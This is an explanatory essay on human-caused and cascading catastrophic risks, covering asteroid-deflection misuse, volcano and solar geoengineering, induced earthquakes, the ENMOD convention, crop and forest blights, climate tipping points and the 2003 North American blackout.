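Since Tambora erupted, people have moved an asteroid slightly, set off earthquakes by accident and made plans to cool the planet. Researchers disagree about how much danger this adds. Much of their debate is about whether protective technologies, such as asteroid defense, could fail or be misused.

### The asteroid deflection dilemma

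The American astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro thought that defending the Earth against asteroids might be riskier than leaving it undefended for a while. In *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), they put the chance of an impact that would disrupt civilization at one in a few thousand per century. They estimated that such an impact might kill 1.5 billion people about once in 500,000 years, an average of 3,000 deaths a year, when smoking was killing about 3 million a year. They accepted that the end of civilization is a different kind of loss from the same number of separate deaths, but said that other unlikely catastrophes then deserve the same attention.

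They also expected plenty of warning, because a telescope survey costing about $300 million could find more than 95% of the large asteroids within 30 years and would probably reveal a dangerous one decades or centuries before it arrived. Humanity would therefore lose almost nothing by waiting to build a defense until a dangerous asteroid was found.

Building an asteroid deflection system early risked misuse, because anyone able to push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth might also be able to push a harmless one onto such a course. Sagan and Ostro considered this harder, but not by orders of magnitude. A rational government would have no reason to try, but they argued that not all leaders are rational, citing Hitler, who ordered the destruction of Germany's own means of survival in 1945. They recommended surveying the sky first and leaving deflection for later.

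If the natural risk is 1 in 5,000 per century, even a perfect defense can lower the risk by only that much. If the defense adds a larger chance of misuse, people are safer without it. Sagan and Ostro thought the chance of misuse was probably much higher than the natural risk, but they had no way to measure it. They also admitted that waiting would not work for comets from the outer solar system, which might give only a few months' warning.

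Most of the replies are about practicality. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, an analysis for charitable donors, points out that hitting the Earth is harder than missing it, because a defender can send the asteroid anywhere else while an attacker has to reach one small target. Suitable objects are rare, and other countries would probably know about any large one. Redirecting it would take at least months, giving them time to notice and push it away again. Only a major space power could attempt this, and it would already have weapons that are faster, cheaper and easier to aim.

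The reply's argument about military usefulness doesn't apply to Sagan and Ostro's imagined tyrant, who doesn't care about it. Founders Pledge also concedes that armed forces have sometimes pursued weapons of mass destruction with little military value. The practical obstacles are a better answer, because a tyrant would need many skilled people to cooperate on a long project that other countries could see and reverse. However, Founders Pledge expects the risk to rise if people settle other parts of the solar system, because settlers might move asteroids routinely and would not live on the planet they were threatening.

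In September 2022 NASA tested asteroid deflection for the first time by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 meters wide that circles a larger one. The crash changed Dimorphos's orbit. The test was much more useful for defense than for an attack. An asteroid that could threaten civilization is at least a kilometer wide, so it would be more than 200 times as heavy as Dimorphos. An attacker would also have to steer the asteroid to a chosen place, while NASA only had to show that the orbit changed.

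Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin (2026), in *Enabling planetary defense*, write that practical constraints have mostly discredited the early fear that asteroids would be used as weapons. They are more concerned about accidents and politics. A failed deflection could move the point of impact from one country to another, or put the asteroid on a path that brings it back years later. Some of the hardware could also damage satellites, so rivals may suspect that a defense program is a weapons program.

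These questions became practical after astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and gave it an initial 1.3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Later observations ruled out this danger. Two groups backed by the United Nations (UN) had begun to coordinate a response, but no one had a clear mandate to act, and the groups' advice does not bind any government.

Sagan and Ostro's advice to wait still looks reasonable for the largest asteroids, since surveys have found none on course to hit the Earth in the next century. The catalog is much less complete for asteroids that could destroy a city or a region. DART's method is best suited to these smaller asteroids, and misusing it on them would not cause a global catastrophe.

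### The ethics of intervening in volcanoes

Volcanoes pose a similar dilemma, although the technology is far less developed. There is no documented case of people causing a large eruption, and geologists can do little to prevent one. In *The Ethics of Volcano Geoengineering*, Cassidy, Sandberg and Mani (2023) ask whether people should alter volcanoes or their eruptions to reduce the danger or to extract energy and minerals. They advise against doing so in the near term because the risks and uncertainties are too great, but they support research.

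Scientists do not know which volcanoes are capable of a very large eruption, and they cannot forecast an eruption's size from its early signs. If an intervention seemed to prevent an eruption, it would be hard to show that the volcano would have erupted without it. If the volcano erupted anyway, people would probably blame the engineers, even if the intervention had not contributed. Cassidy and colleagues note that people generally judge harm from an action more harshly than the same harm from doing nothing, and philosophers disagree about whether they are right to.

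Consent is another problem. An intervention might protect distant countries while exposing people nearby to new risks. The country where the volcano is may not be able to afford the research, and its neighbors may have no say in the decision.

The military concern is that knowledge gained for protection could help an attacker. During the Second World War a few people proposed turning volcanoes against the enemy, but nothing came of it. Such an attack would be indiscriminate, and Cassidy and colleagues conclude that it would be a war crime under modern law. They see little information hazard (a risk from spreading true information) in publishing research, because cost and visibility limit most interventions.

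Cassidy and colleagues argue for research because people can also die when a hazard is poorly understood. In 1986 a cloud of carbon dioxide from Lake Nyos, a volcanic lake in Cameroon, suffocated about 1,700 people. Engineers later made the lake safer by releasing its gas gradually, which they could not have done responsibly without first studying the lake. A government facing an eruption might also attempt a desperate intervention, and earlier research could help it judge whether the attempt was likely to make matters worse. Cassidy and colleagues want public participation, independent assessment and open results, with rules in place before anyone intervenes.

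This is a reasonable case for studying safety, but Cassidy and colleagues leave open how likely misuse is and whether any large intervention would work.

### Earthquakes that people have caused

Earthquakes are the clearest evidence that people can release energy stored in the Earth. The slow movement of the Earth's crust strains the rock along faults over hundreds or thousands of years. Dams, mines, gas fields, geothermal projects and the underground disposal of wastewater have all disturbed faults enough to cause earthquakes, and most of the energy released was already stored in the rock.

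In December 1967 an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 struck near the new Koyna dam in western India and killed about 180 people. Most seismologists attribute it to the dam's reservoir. Some researchers have suggested that a reservoir also hastened the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China, which left about 87,000 people dead or missing, but others think the reservoir's effect was too small to matter.

The size of an operation is a poor guide to the size of the earthquake it might trigger. In November 2017, a magnitude 5.5 earthquake in Pohang, South Korea, injured 135 people and caused more than $75 million in direct damage. A government-appointed panel later concluded that a geothermal project had triggered it. The earthquake was larger than standard forecasts based on the scale of the work allowed, because the strain in the fault determined its size.

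Even so, the damage was regional. Shaking weakens with distance, and a slip on one fault does not set off faults around the world. Each step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so the Koyna earthquake released roughly a ten-thousandth of the energy of the magnitude 9 earthquake that struck Japan in 2011. Natural earthquakes have not come close to a global catastrophe either. The deadliest on record, in the Chinese province of Shaanxi in 1556, is said to have killed 830,000 people, or about 0.2% of humanity at the time. To kill 10% of humanity, an earthquake caused by people would have to be far deadlier than any on record.

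Regulators have had some success in reducing the risk. Before 2009, Oklahoma typically had one or two earthquakes of magnitude 3 or above a year. In 2015 it had about 900, mainly because oil and gas companies were disposing of wastewater underground. State officials ordered large cuts in disposal and closed some wells, and by 2019 the annual number had fallen below 100. In the Netherlands, earthquakes from the Groningen gas field damaged tens of thousands of homes, although the strongest was only magnitude 3.6. The government ended regular production in 2023 and closed the field by law the next year.

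Many countries now use "traffic light" rules that require companies to slow down or stop when tremors reach a set size. These rules have limits. At Pohang, the main earthquake came almost two months after the operators stopped pumping. In England, the government suspended fracking (breaking up rock to extract gas) in 2019, after a magnitude 2.9 tremor and a report that the regulator could not reliably predict the next one.

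None of these companies wanted an earthquake, and none could have chosen its size or date. The triggers were small compared with the energy they released, but they were still industrial operations.

### Cooling the planet like a volcano

Stratospheric aerosol injection is a proposal to slow global warming by keeping a thin layer of reflective particles in the stratosphere. The particles would block some sunlight, as Tambora's did, but people would have to keep replacing them. *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a briefing from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, warns that even limiting a temporary overshoot of 1.5°C might require more than a century of injections.

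Only a state or a group of states could sustain a very large solar geoengineering program. Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, assume that such a program would use hundreds of aircraft and cost about $50 billion to set up and $12.5 billion a year to run. That is well beyond a small group's means, but a large economy could afford it.

The Royal Society finds robust evidence that a globally coordinated program could lower the average temperature and reduce some of the harm from warming. It would not stop carbon dioxide from making the oceans more acidic, and it would reduce global rainfall more than if lower greenhouse gas levels produced the same cooling. A country acting alone might also change rainfall in distant regions.

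In *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, Tang and Kemp (2021) examined how stratospheric aerosol injection could contribute to a global catastrophe. They found no known direct environmental effect that seemed remotely capable of causing one, though they could not rule out unexpected effects. They also considered direct use as a weapon unlikely, because the effects would be imprecise and hard to manage. They were more worried about conflict over who controls the program and about the program stopping suddenly.

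### How dangerous is termination shock?

A program of this kind hides warming without removing its cause. If a large program stopped, decades of hidden warming would arrive quickly, which researchers call termination shock. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), a study of how financial markets might price the danger, explains that the warming would be abrupt because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, while the particles disappear within one or two years. The Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering: Assessing Risks in the Era of Planetary Security* (2025) lists termination shock as one of three forms of global catastrophic risk from geoengineering.

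The energy balance used for Tambora gives a rough estimate of how quickly the surface would warm after injection stops. If a program had kept the surface 2°C cooler than it would otherwise be, and its particles then thinned as quickly as Tambora's did, the surface would warm by only 0.1°C in the first year but by 1.5°C in ten years. Warming would be fastest after a little over two years, at about 0.22°C a year, roughly nine times the present rate. The first-year figure is probably too low, because land warms faster than the deep layer of water in the equation.

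People and ecosystems would have little time to adapt. *What Is Termination Shock?* (2026), an explainer from SRM360, a website about these proposals, cites a study in which species would have to migrate almost three times as fast to stay in a suitable climate as they would under moderate warming.

In June 2026 four prominent climate scientists, including Michael Mann and Valérie Masson-Delmotte, warned that a program could not be allowed to lapse once it began. CleanTechnica's *Termination Shock* (2026) reports that they said it would have to continue for a century or more.

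Parker and Irvine had already disputed the claim that such a program can never stop. They argue that termination shock requires a large amount of hidden warming and a sudden stop that lasts many months or longer. In climate models, about half of the eventual warming from a sudden change comes within ten years, so a program offsetting 0.4°C of warming could stop overnight if 0.2°C of extra warming per decade is acceptable. A larger program could be phased out without a shock over about 50 years for each degree of cooling.

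Parker and Irvine also think that governments would have time to restart the program after an accident or an attack. The particles lose only about 8% of their effect in the first month and take more than eight months to lose half. SRM360 cites a study in which a one-year interruption reduced a large program's cooling by about 20%, most of which soon returned. If several countries kept spare equipment, neither a local disaster nor a single government could end the program, because the others could continue it. This would protect against a sudden stop, but Parker and Irvine acknowledge that it could also leave countries harmed by the program unable to end it.

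They calculate that if the United States or China lost 70% of its economic output, it could still run the program for less than 1% of what remained. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21%. Money is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle, but a country that had lost 70% of its output might not have a working government.

Tang and Kemp make a similar objection. After a nuclear war or a very deadly pandemic, governments might have more urgent things to do than restart a cooling program, and might not trust one another enough to cooperate. Smoke from a nuclear war could add to the cooling at first, but the warming that the program had masked would then arrive while the survivors were still trying to recover. Parker and Irvine accept that a disaster on this scale could end the program and that the resulting warming could make the disaster worse. On this view, termination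 shock is mainly an amplifier, triggered by another catastrophe.

The two sides disagree most about how competent governments would be. Parker and Irvine think it would be absurdly reckless not to keep backups, but they cite the flood defenses of New Orleans and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of inadequate precautions. Estrada, Bastien-Olvera and colleagues (2026), in *Economic assessment of SRM under socio-political and geophysical tipping dynamics*, add that the world would probably turn to solar geoengineering because it had failed to cooperate on reducing emissions. Running the program safely would require the same kind of cooperation. They find it beneficial only with strong emission cuts, a very low risk of failure and a gradual phase-out.

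Their economic model is unusual because the speed of warming matters as well as the amount. It gives the chance of catastrophic damage as

chance = 1/(1 + *e*^(−2(*δ* − 8))),

where *δ* is the warming in a year divided by a "safe" rate of 0.015°C. The chance is 50% when warming is eight times the safe rate. If it happens when the world is 3°C warmer than before industrialization, the catastrophe costs 25% of global economic output.

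Combining this formula with the energy balance above, and adding 0.025°C a year for ordinary warming, shows that the chance of catastrophe rises steeply with the amount of warming a program hides. Stopping a program that hides 0.5°C gives a chance below 1%. At 1°C the chance is about 90%, and at 2°C catastrophe is close to certain. This is consistent with Parker and Irvine's view that small programs are fairly safe to stop. For larger programs, the result depends heavily on the number 8, and Estrada and colleagues call the calibration of their model speculative. In *Termination shock could make the cost of climate damage even higher*, Luhn quotes the climate economist Gernot Wagner, who said the study shows that solar geoengineering is "riskier than it looks at first glance" but also wanted more research.

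The danger thus depends mostly on how much warming a program offsets and on whether anyone could restart it. Nobody has shown that termination shock alone would kill a tenth of humanity, and a 25% economic loss would not necessarily mean that many deaths. A small group could not create the conditions for termination shock, because a state would first have to run a very large program for decades.

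### What the 1977 convention bans

During the Vietnam War, the US military seeded clouds to prolong the monsoon and disrupt North Vietnamese supply lines. Anger about this helped bring about the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD), which opened for signature in 1977 and took effect in 1978. Its members promise not to use environmental modification against one another for military or other hostile purposes if the effects would be "widespread, long-lasting or severe".

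The convention's ban applies if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. The negotiators took "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometers, "long-lasting" to mean months, or about a season, and "severe" to mean serious or significant harm to human life, natural resources or the economy. The convention covers the deliberate manipulation of natural processes in the Earth's rocks, water, air and living things, and in outer space. The negotiators gave earthquakes and changes in climate as examples. The ban would almost certainly cover hostile use of a volcano, and it would probably cover steering an asteroid toward another country.

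The ban applies only to hostile use, and the convention expressly permits peaceful environmental modification. It therefore doesn't cover companies that cause earthquakes by accident, and it would not stop a government from cooling the planet for its own benefit, even if rainfall failed in a neighboring country as a result. It also doesn't prohibit research on these techniques or the equipment to carry them out.

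Fewer than half of the world's countries have joined the convention, and members make the promise only to one another. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action, including action against itself. The convention also doesn't require a country that runs a peaceful cooling program to keep backups or to phase the program out slowly.

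## Can ecosystems and the climate turn a small push into a large loss?

The earthquakes and cooling schemes in the previous section required a company or a government. A living thing can cause widespread harm with much less human effort because it reproduces. Diseases of trees, crops and frogs have crossed continents after people moved them by accident. Climate scientists often describe tipping points as small changes with large results too, but the small change that triggers a tipping point in the climate comes after an enormous one.

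### Three accidental introductions

The American chestnut was once among the most common trees in the eastern United States. The American Chestnut Foundation, in *American Chestnut History*, puts their number at nearly four billion, and the reference publisher EBSCO at four to six billion. In 1904 people in New York City noticed that a fungus was killing the trees. It had probably arrived from Asia some years earlier. The fungus spread about 25 miles a year, and by 1950 about 99.9% of the trees were dead.

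Officials and landowners tried chemicals, and cut and burned whole stands of chestnuts, but nothing stopped the blight. Many owners also felled healthy trees to sell the timber while they could, and may have destroyed some that would have resisted the disease.

At 25 miles a year, the blight would have traveled 1,150 miles between 1904 and 1950, roughly the length of the chestnut's range. The area behind an advancing front grows with the square of time, so it quadruples when the time doubles. This growth is fast, but far slower than repeated doubling, which produces about a thousandfold increase after ten doublings.

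The fungus doesn't kill the roots. ESF, New York's state college of environmental science and forestry, reports that there may be 60 million clumps of chestnut sprouts in the state, which grow for a while before the blight kills them back to the ground. *Chestnut Blight*, from the National Invasive Species Information Center, describes the loss as the near elimination of mature trees. Other species filled the gaps in the forest. Families in the Appalachian Mountains lost timber and a nut crop that they had eaten, sold and fed to their pigs, but there was no famine.

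Potato blight reached Europe in 1845 and caused a famine. It ruined about a third of Ireland's crop that year and most of the next one. Of the roughly 8.5 million people in Ireland before the famine, about a million died over the following years, mostly of diseases such as typhus and dysentery, and at least another million emigrated. The blight also ruined crops in Belgium, the Netherlands and Prussia, where perhaps 100,000 people died in all.

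Ireland suffered so much more because some three million of its people ate little except potatoes, and because of decisions in London. In the summer of 1847 government soup kitchens fed about three million people a day. The government closed them that autumn and left relief to local taxpayers, many of whom were ruined themselves. It also refused to ban grain exports, a step Canada had taken in 1816. Historians doubt that a ban alone would have made up for the lost potatoes. The blight was milder in 1847, but the harvest was small because hungry families had eaten the potatoes they would have planted. The blight returned in 1848. Farmers had no effective treatment until the 1880s, when they began to spray with copper compounds.

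The amphibian disease took much longer to identify. Frogs were already vanishing from protected forests in the 1970s and 1980s, but scientists did not describe the fungus responsible until the late 1990s. In 2019 the ecologist Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated that it had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, about 6.5% of all known amphibians, and that 90 were probably extinct. They found signs of recovery in 12% of the declining species. Other researchers replied that the evidence for many of the 501 species was thin, but they did not dispute that the fungus had devastated some well-studied populations. People had carried the fungus between continents without knowing it existed, and had cleared so much habitat that some species had nowhere else to survive. Zoos now keep captive colonies of several of these species.

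Each of these diseases could infect only a limited range of hosts, mainly chestnuts, potatoes and their relatives, or amphibians. (Some scientists fear that mirror life, a hypothetical kind of organism covered in a later section, might lack such limits.) The potato famine was by far the deadliest for people. It killed about 12% of Ireland's population but only about 0.1% of the world's, similar to the share that COVID-19 killed.

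### A system with two stable states

The climate can tip without anything copying itself, much as a chair can. If you lean back slightly on a chair's hind legs, it drops back onto all four, but once you pass the balance point, it falls over by itself and lies stably on its back. Setting it upright takes much more effort than the last bit of leaning did.

A short equation behaves the same way. Let *x* be the state of the system, and suppose that

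change in *x* per unit of time = *x* − *x*³ + *push*.

With no push, the system can rest at *x* = −1 or *x* = +1, with the balance point at zero. If it starts at −1 and the push increases slowly, *x* has moved only to −0.63 by the time the push reaches 0.38. At 0.39 the lower resting state no longer exists, and *x* rises to 1.16. This last increase of 0.01 in the push moved *x* by 1.79, about 350 times as far as the first increase of 0.01, which moved it by 0.005.

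The change remains after the push ends, because *x* = +1 is also a resting state. The push has to fall below −0.385 before *x* returns to the lower state. Scientists call this lag hysteresis, and it is why they often describe tipping as irreversible.

A system takes time to collapse after crossing the threshold. If the push stays at 0.39, the change takes about five times as long as it would at 0.5, because the system stays longer near its old resting state. It can still recover if the push falls soon enough. A melting ice sheet may therefore survive a few decades of excessive warmth that would kill a coral reef.

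### How close are reefs, ice, forests and currents?

The most thorough recent assessment is *The Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, edited by Lenton, Milkoreit and colleagues. In its chapter *Status of Earth system tipping points*, Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues (2025) rate their confidence that each system can tip. High confidence means that several independent kinds of evidence, such as ancient climate records and computer models, all indicate that the system could tip under plausible conditions in the coming centuries to millennia, not that it will.

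The thresholds below are in degrees of global warming since preindustrial times. The world has now warmed by about 1.4°C. The figure for the Atlantic comes from the report's online summary, *Earth System Tipping Point Risks* (Global Tipping Points), and the others come from Armstrong McKay and colleagues.

| System | Estimated threshold | Confidence that it can tip |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.0–1.5°C; best estimate 1.2°C | High, for single reefs and regional clusters |
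| Greenland ice sheet | 0.8–3.4°C | High |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1–3°C | High |
| Amazon rainforest | 1.5–6°C | High locally, medium regionally, low for the whole forest |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | About 2°C | Medium |

Corals that stay too warm for too long bleach, meaning they expel the algae that feed them and turn white. If they die, seaweed can take over the reef and keep new corals from settling, so the reef has a second stable state. Between 2023 and April 2025, about 84% of the world's reefs had enough heat to cause bleaching, compared with 66% in the previous global bleaching event. Many bleached corals recover, so the share that died is smaller. About 14% of the world's coral disappeared between 2009 and 2018.

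These projections may somewhat overstate the losses. Armstrong McKay and colleagues cite a review which found that the methods predicting the worst losses were cited disproportionately often. Laboratory work suggests that some species could adapt to modest further warming, though no one has confirmed this in the sea, where corals also face pollution and overfishing.

On Greenland, melting lowers the surface of the ice into warmer air, which melts it faster. Below a certain height, the ice sheet would keep shrinking even if warming stopped. In West Antarctica, much of the ice rests on ground below sea level that slopes downward inland. As the edge retreats, it reaches thicker ice, which flows into the sea more quickly. Greenland holds enough ice to raise sea level by about 7 meters, and West Antarctica by about 5. The Greenland ice sheet partly collapsed during a warm period more than 115,000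 years ago, which is one reason scientists are highly confident that it can do so again.

In November 2026, researchers at the University of Exeter and the British Antarctic Survey warned that both ice sheets may already have passed their tipping points (Morrison, 2026, *Polar ‘tipping points’ warning as global warming approaches 1.5°C*). The evidence for parts of West Antarctica is mixed. Armstrong McKay and colleagues cite one modeling study that found the Amundsen Sea region may have crossed its threshold and another that found it had not.

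The Amazon makes part of its own rain because its trees return water to the air, and the wind carries it to other parts of the forest. Losing trees therefore reduces rainfall, and a drier forest burns more easily. In one modeling study, regional dieback occurred at 3.7 to 4.0°C of warming from climate change alone, but at 1.5 to 1.9°C when 22 to 28% of the forest had also been cleared. Models disagree about where dieback would start. A more detailed simulation of storms found that rainfall depended less on the trees, but it covered only a short period.

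### What experts dispute about the Atlantic

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. Warming and fresh water from rain and melting ice make the surface water lighter, so less of it sinks. A weaker current also brings less salt north, which makes the water lighter still. A collapse would make northern Europe much colder and shift rainfall in the tropics.

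Experts disagree more about the Atlantic Ocean circulation than about ice sheets or reefs. In June 2026, 61 of them from 11 countries met to work out what they agreed on, and *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results. The experts broadly agreed that the circulation will weaken as the world warms, and that about 20 years of direct measurements are too few to separate human influence from natural variation. They disagreed about whether it has already weakened since 1850 and whether it could tip under realistic warming.

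They also agreed that statistical early warnings are not yet reliable. These warnings look for a system recovering more slowly from small knocks, which might reveal that a threshold is near. The idea is sound, and in the equation above, recovery is about ten times slower at a push of 0.38 than with no push. Some studies have used such signals to argue that a collapse could begin within decades, but the real ocean is much more complicated than the equation, and false alarms are likely.

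Many of the computer experiments behind these fears are also unrealistic. Researchers often make the circulation collapse in a model by adding fresh water to the North Atlantic, sometimes faster than Greenland's melting ice could supply it. MacGilchrist and colleagues recommend raising carbon dioxide in the model instead, because a warmer atmosphere may weaken the circulation in a different way than fresh water does.

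The circulation may not have a fixed temperature threshold. Researchers at Utrecht University found that whether it collapses could depend on how fast the planet warms, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026). If so, listing a single threshold temperature in a table is misleading, and the rapid warming after a failed solar geoengineering program might be more dangerous than the same amount of warming spread over a century.

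### Could one tipping event set off another?

Meltwater from Greenland could weaken the Atlantic circulation, which could change rainfall over the Amazon. Armstrong McKay and colleagues list 20 such links between tipping systems, and 45% of them involve the Atlantic circulation. Most of the links make a second tipping event more likely, but a few make one less likely. For example, a collapse of the Atlantic circulation might bring more rain to the southern Amazon, and meltwater from West Antarctica might help stabilize the Atlantic circulation.

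In 2021 Nico Wunderling and colleagues tested how such a chain might unfold. They built a simple model of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Atlantic circulation and the Amazon, and ran it millions of times with different tipping thresholds and strengths of the links between systems. The links generally lowered the temperature at which systems tipped. The ice sheets often started the chain, and the Atlantic circulation passed it on. Because the strengths of the links are so uncertain, the results are better evidence that cascades are possible than of how likely they are.

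A climate cascade could also be very slow. If an ice sheet has to half melt before it stops an ocean current, the current may stop centuries after the ice sheet crossed its threshold.

Some links act through global temperature. Thawing permafrost (ground that stays frozen all year) releases carbon dioxide and methane, which cause more warming and more thawing. Morrison reports an estimate that emissions from permafrost, wetlands, lakes, rivers and wildfires could amplify warming by 20 to 30%. In the feedback formula from the first section, that corresponds to an *f* of about 0.2, well short of a runaway. Armstrong McKay and colleagues do not expect the world's permafrost to tip as a whole. Patches can collapse suddenly, but at different times, so the global thaw is gradual.

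### How small is the push?

Morrison defines a tipping point as a small change that triggers a significant, often irreversible transformation. This definition describes only the last step, because most of the effort goes into bringing a system to its threshold, as the first section noted.

The push on the climate has been about two centuries of burning fossil fuels and clearing land. Even a last step of one hundredth of a degree would be large by human standards. According to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, a trillion tons of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45°C. One hundredth of a degree therefore takes about 22 billion tons, or roughly half a year of the world's emissions.

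Responsibility for the emissions is concentrated, but not enough to make the push small. Arnscheidt and colleagues cite a finding that 78 companies and state producers account for more than 70% of all carbon dioxide emissions to date. These producers include some of the largest enterprises in history, yet they average only about 1% of emissions each, and billions of customers burned what they sold.

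A smaller group could do more in a place that is already under stress. The Amazon study suggests that clearing about a quarter of the forest lowers its threshold by roughly 2°C. But a quarter of the Amazon is more than a million square kilometers, and clearing that much takes many ranchers, loggers and road builders several decades. Governments can also see it happening, and Brazil has more than once sharply cut the rate of clearing by enforcing its laws.

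The accidental introductions were different because the initial push really was tiny. The loss of the chestnut forests did not depend on a century of earlier human changes to them. In Ireland, however, potato blight became a catastrophe partly because millions of poor families depended on one crop, and that dependence had taken generations to develop.

### Does tipping language mislead?

In late 2024 the climate scientist Robert Kopp and colleagues argued in *Nature Climate Change* that talk of tipping points confuses people and can distract from urgent action. The term covers everything from the death of one reef to the melting of a continent's ice over thousands of years. It suggests sudden change at a known threshold, but the change may be slow and the threshold uncertain by several degrees. They also worried that people who hear a threshold has been passed may conclude it is too late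 to act.

Researchers who use the term "tipping point" reply that it refers to change that sustains itself, even if that change is slow. They also do not apply it to every system. Armstrong McKay and colleagues have high confidence that Arctic summer sea ice is not a tipping system, even though it is disappearing. Scientists once thought it would reach a tipping point, but later work found negative feedbacks that slow its loss. Armstrong McKay and colleagues also doubt that the jet stream or El Niño can tip.

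In response to fatalism, they say that further warming still matters after a threshold is crossed. Helen Millman, one of the researchers behind the November 2026 warning, said that if the world exceeds 1.5°C, "the next target must be 1.51°C – not 2°C". The delay in the equation above supports this, because a system only slightly past its threshold changes more slowly and has longer to recover.

News reports in 2025 that coral reefs were passing their tipping point may have left readers confused, because they sounded like the discovery of a sudden event. In *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A* (2025), McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta explain that the world had already exceeded the central estimate for that tipping point, 1.2°C of warming, by 2023. Since then, bleaching had become more severe and they had become certain that warming would soon reach 1.5°C. "It's a process," they write,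 and reject the idea that all reefs are now lost.

The criticism is strongest for the Atlantic circulation. Global Tipping Points states in its summary that the circulation "likely" has a tipping point around 2°C of warming. But Armstrong McKay and colleagues have only medium confidence that it can tip at all, and the experts at the 2026 workshop could not agree that it would tip under realistic warming. Tipping-point language fits ice sheets and reefs better, provided that writers give the ranges and say how long the change would take.

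### Is there an ecological route to global catastrophe?

Chestnut blight caused a regional loss over about half a century. The amphibian fungus reached several continents over a similar period but killed few, if any, people directly. Potato blight caused a disaster in only two seasons, but most of the deaths were in one country.

Climate tipping points could affect many more people, though usually more slowly. The National Oceanography Centre (2025) estimates that nearly a billion people depend on warm-water reefs, which could mostly disappear within decades, although small refuges may survive. Most of those people would lose food, income or protection from storms rather than their lives. Losing both large ice sheets would raise the sea enough to threaten coasts where more than two billion people live. But Greenland's ice would take 1,000 to 10,000 years to melt, so the resulting 7-meter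 rise would average 0.7 to 7 millimeters a year. West Antarctica could lose its ice faster. In one set of models with very high emissions, that loss raised the sea by up to 4.4 meters by 2300. Even then, people would have generations to move, though moving whole cities and some whole island countries could cause great hardship and conflict.

A sudden fall in food production could more plausibly kill that many people. Global Tipping Points estimates that disrupted monsoons put more people at risk than any other tipping event, but the evidence that monsoons can tip is weak. A collapse of the Atlantic circulation could also damage harvests on several continents. Global Tipping Points describes its analysis of the effects on people as initial, and infers much of it from research on ordinary climate change.

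In a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), the political scientist Luke Kemp concludes that no one knows whether climate change and other ecological damage could lead to human extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at about 1 in 1,000. Kemp objects that Ord mainly considered whether heat would make the entire planet uninhabitable, which leaves out famine, war and political collapse. The objection is fair, but it doesn't provide a better estimate. Kemp's example of how humanity might die out combines 4°C of warming with a nuclear war and a pandemic.

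Kemp's best evidence is historical. Climate probably played a central role in all five great mass extinctions, and droughts contributed to the fall of several states and empires. But societies differed greatly in how well they coped. The Maya city of Caracol, in present-day Belize, survived one severe drought with little sign of breakdown. A similar drought later coincided with the city's collapse, when it was already suffering from war and inequality.

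Research on the worst outcomes is also thin. Kemp cites a survey in which more than 60% of IPCC authors expected at least 3°C of warming by 2100, yet less than 10% of the temperatures mentioned in the panel's reports were that high. Cheaper renewable energy has recently made the highest emissions scenarios less likely, but it is still unclear how eight billion people would feed themselves if several major harvests failed for years in a row.

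## How do local failures spread through infrastructure?

After a bad harvest, getting food to people would depend on ports, railways, cold stores and payment systems, nearly all of which need electricity, fuel or communications. These systems sometimes fail in cascades. A power grid can collapse in under two minutes, and engineers have reconstructed several such collapses almost second by second.

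### How one failure leads to the next

In a power grid, failures spread mainly because the load on a failed line shifts to other lines. Suppose three lines supply a city and each carries 60% of its capacity. If one fails, the other two carry 90% each and the city keeps its power. If each had been carrying 70%, the remaining two would have to carry 105% and would soon fail as well. Real lines don't share load so evenly, but the principle holds. Grid operators therefore follow the N-1 rule, which requires that the grid be able to lose any single component without further failures.

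Failures also spread when one service depends on another. Phone masts need electricity, and the crews who repair power lines need phones. In supply chains, the weak point is often a lack of stock. A factory with two weeks of parts can keep running through a one-week interruption, but a factory with one day of parts stops on the second day and fails to supply its own customers.

Spare line capacity, backup batteries and full warehouses give people time to repair a failure before it spreads, but they cost money every day and aren't needed on most days.

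### The 2003 blackout in North America

On August 14, 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario lost power. The official *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004) traces the blackout to Ohio, where a utility had let trees grow too close to its lines. Starting at 3:05 p.m., several high-voltage lines there failed, and each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The utility's alarm software had also stopped working, so its operators did not realize how serious the situation was.

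For an hour, the grid had time to settle after each failure. Then, just before 4:06 p.m., another major line disconnected. Within about seven minutes, more than 500 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

Protective devices called relays sped up the collapse. Relays disconnect a line when they measure the high current and low voltage typical of a short circuit. A badly overloaded line can produce similar readings, so relays disconnected lines that had no fault, which overloaded others. But the relays also prevented a longer blackout by disconnecting power plants before the surges could wreck them, which left most of the plants in good condition to restart.

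The inquiry found several reasons why the cascade stopped. The surges weakened with distance, and neighboring regions with denser, higher-voltage networks absorbed them. Once enough lines had disconnected, the northeast was cut off from the rest of the eastern grid, so the collapse could not spread further south or west. Inside the isolated area, most of New England kept its power because it had enough generation to match demand.

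Automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers to save the rest when a grid runs short of power, also helped. But Cleveland and Akron had none that responded to low voltage. The inquiry concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts there in time might have prevented the whole blackout, which cut off 61,800 megawatts, about 40 times as much.

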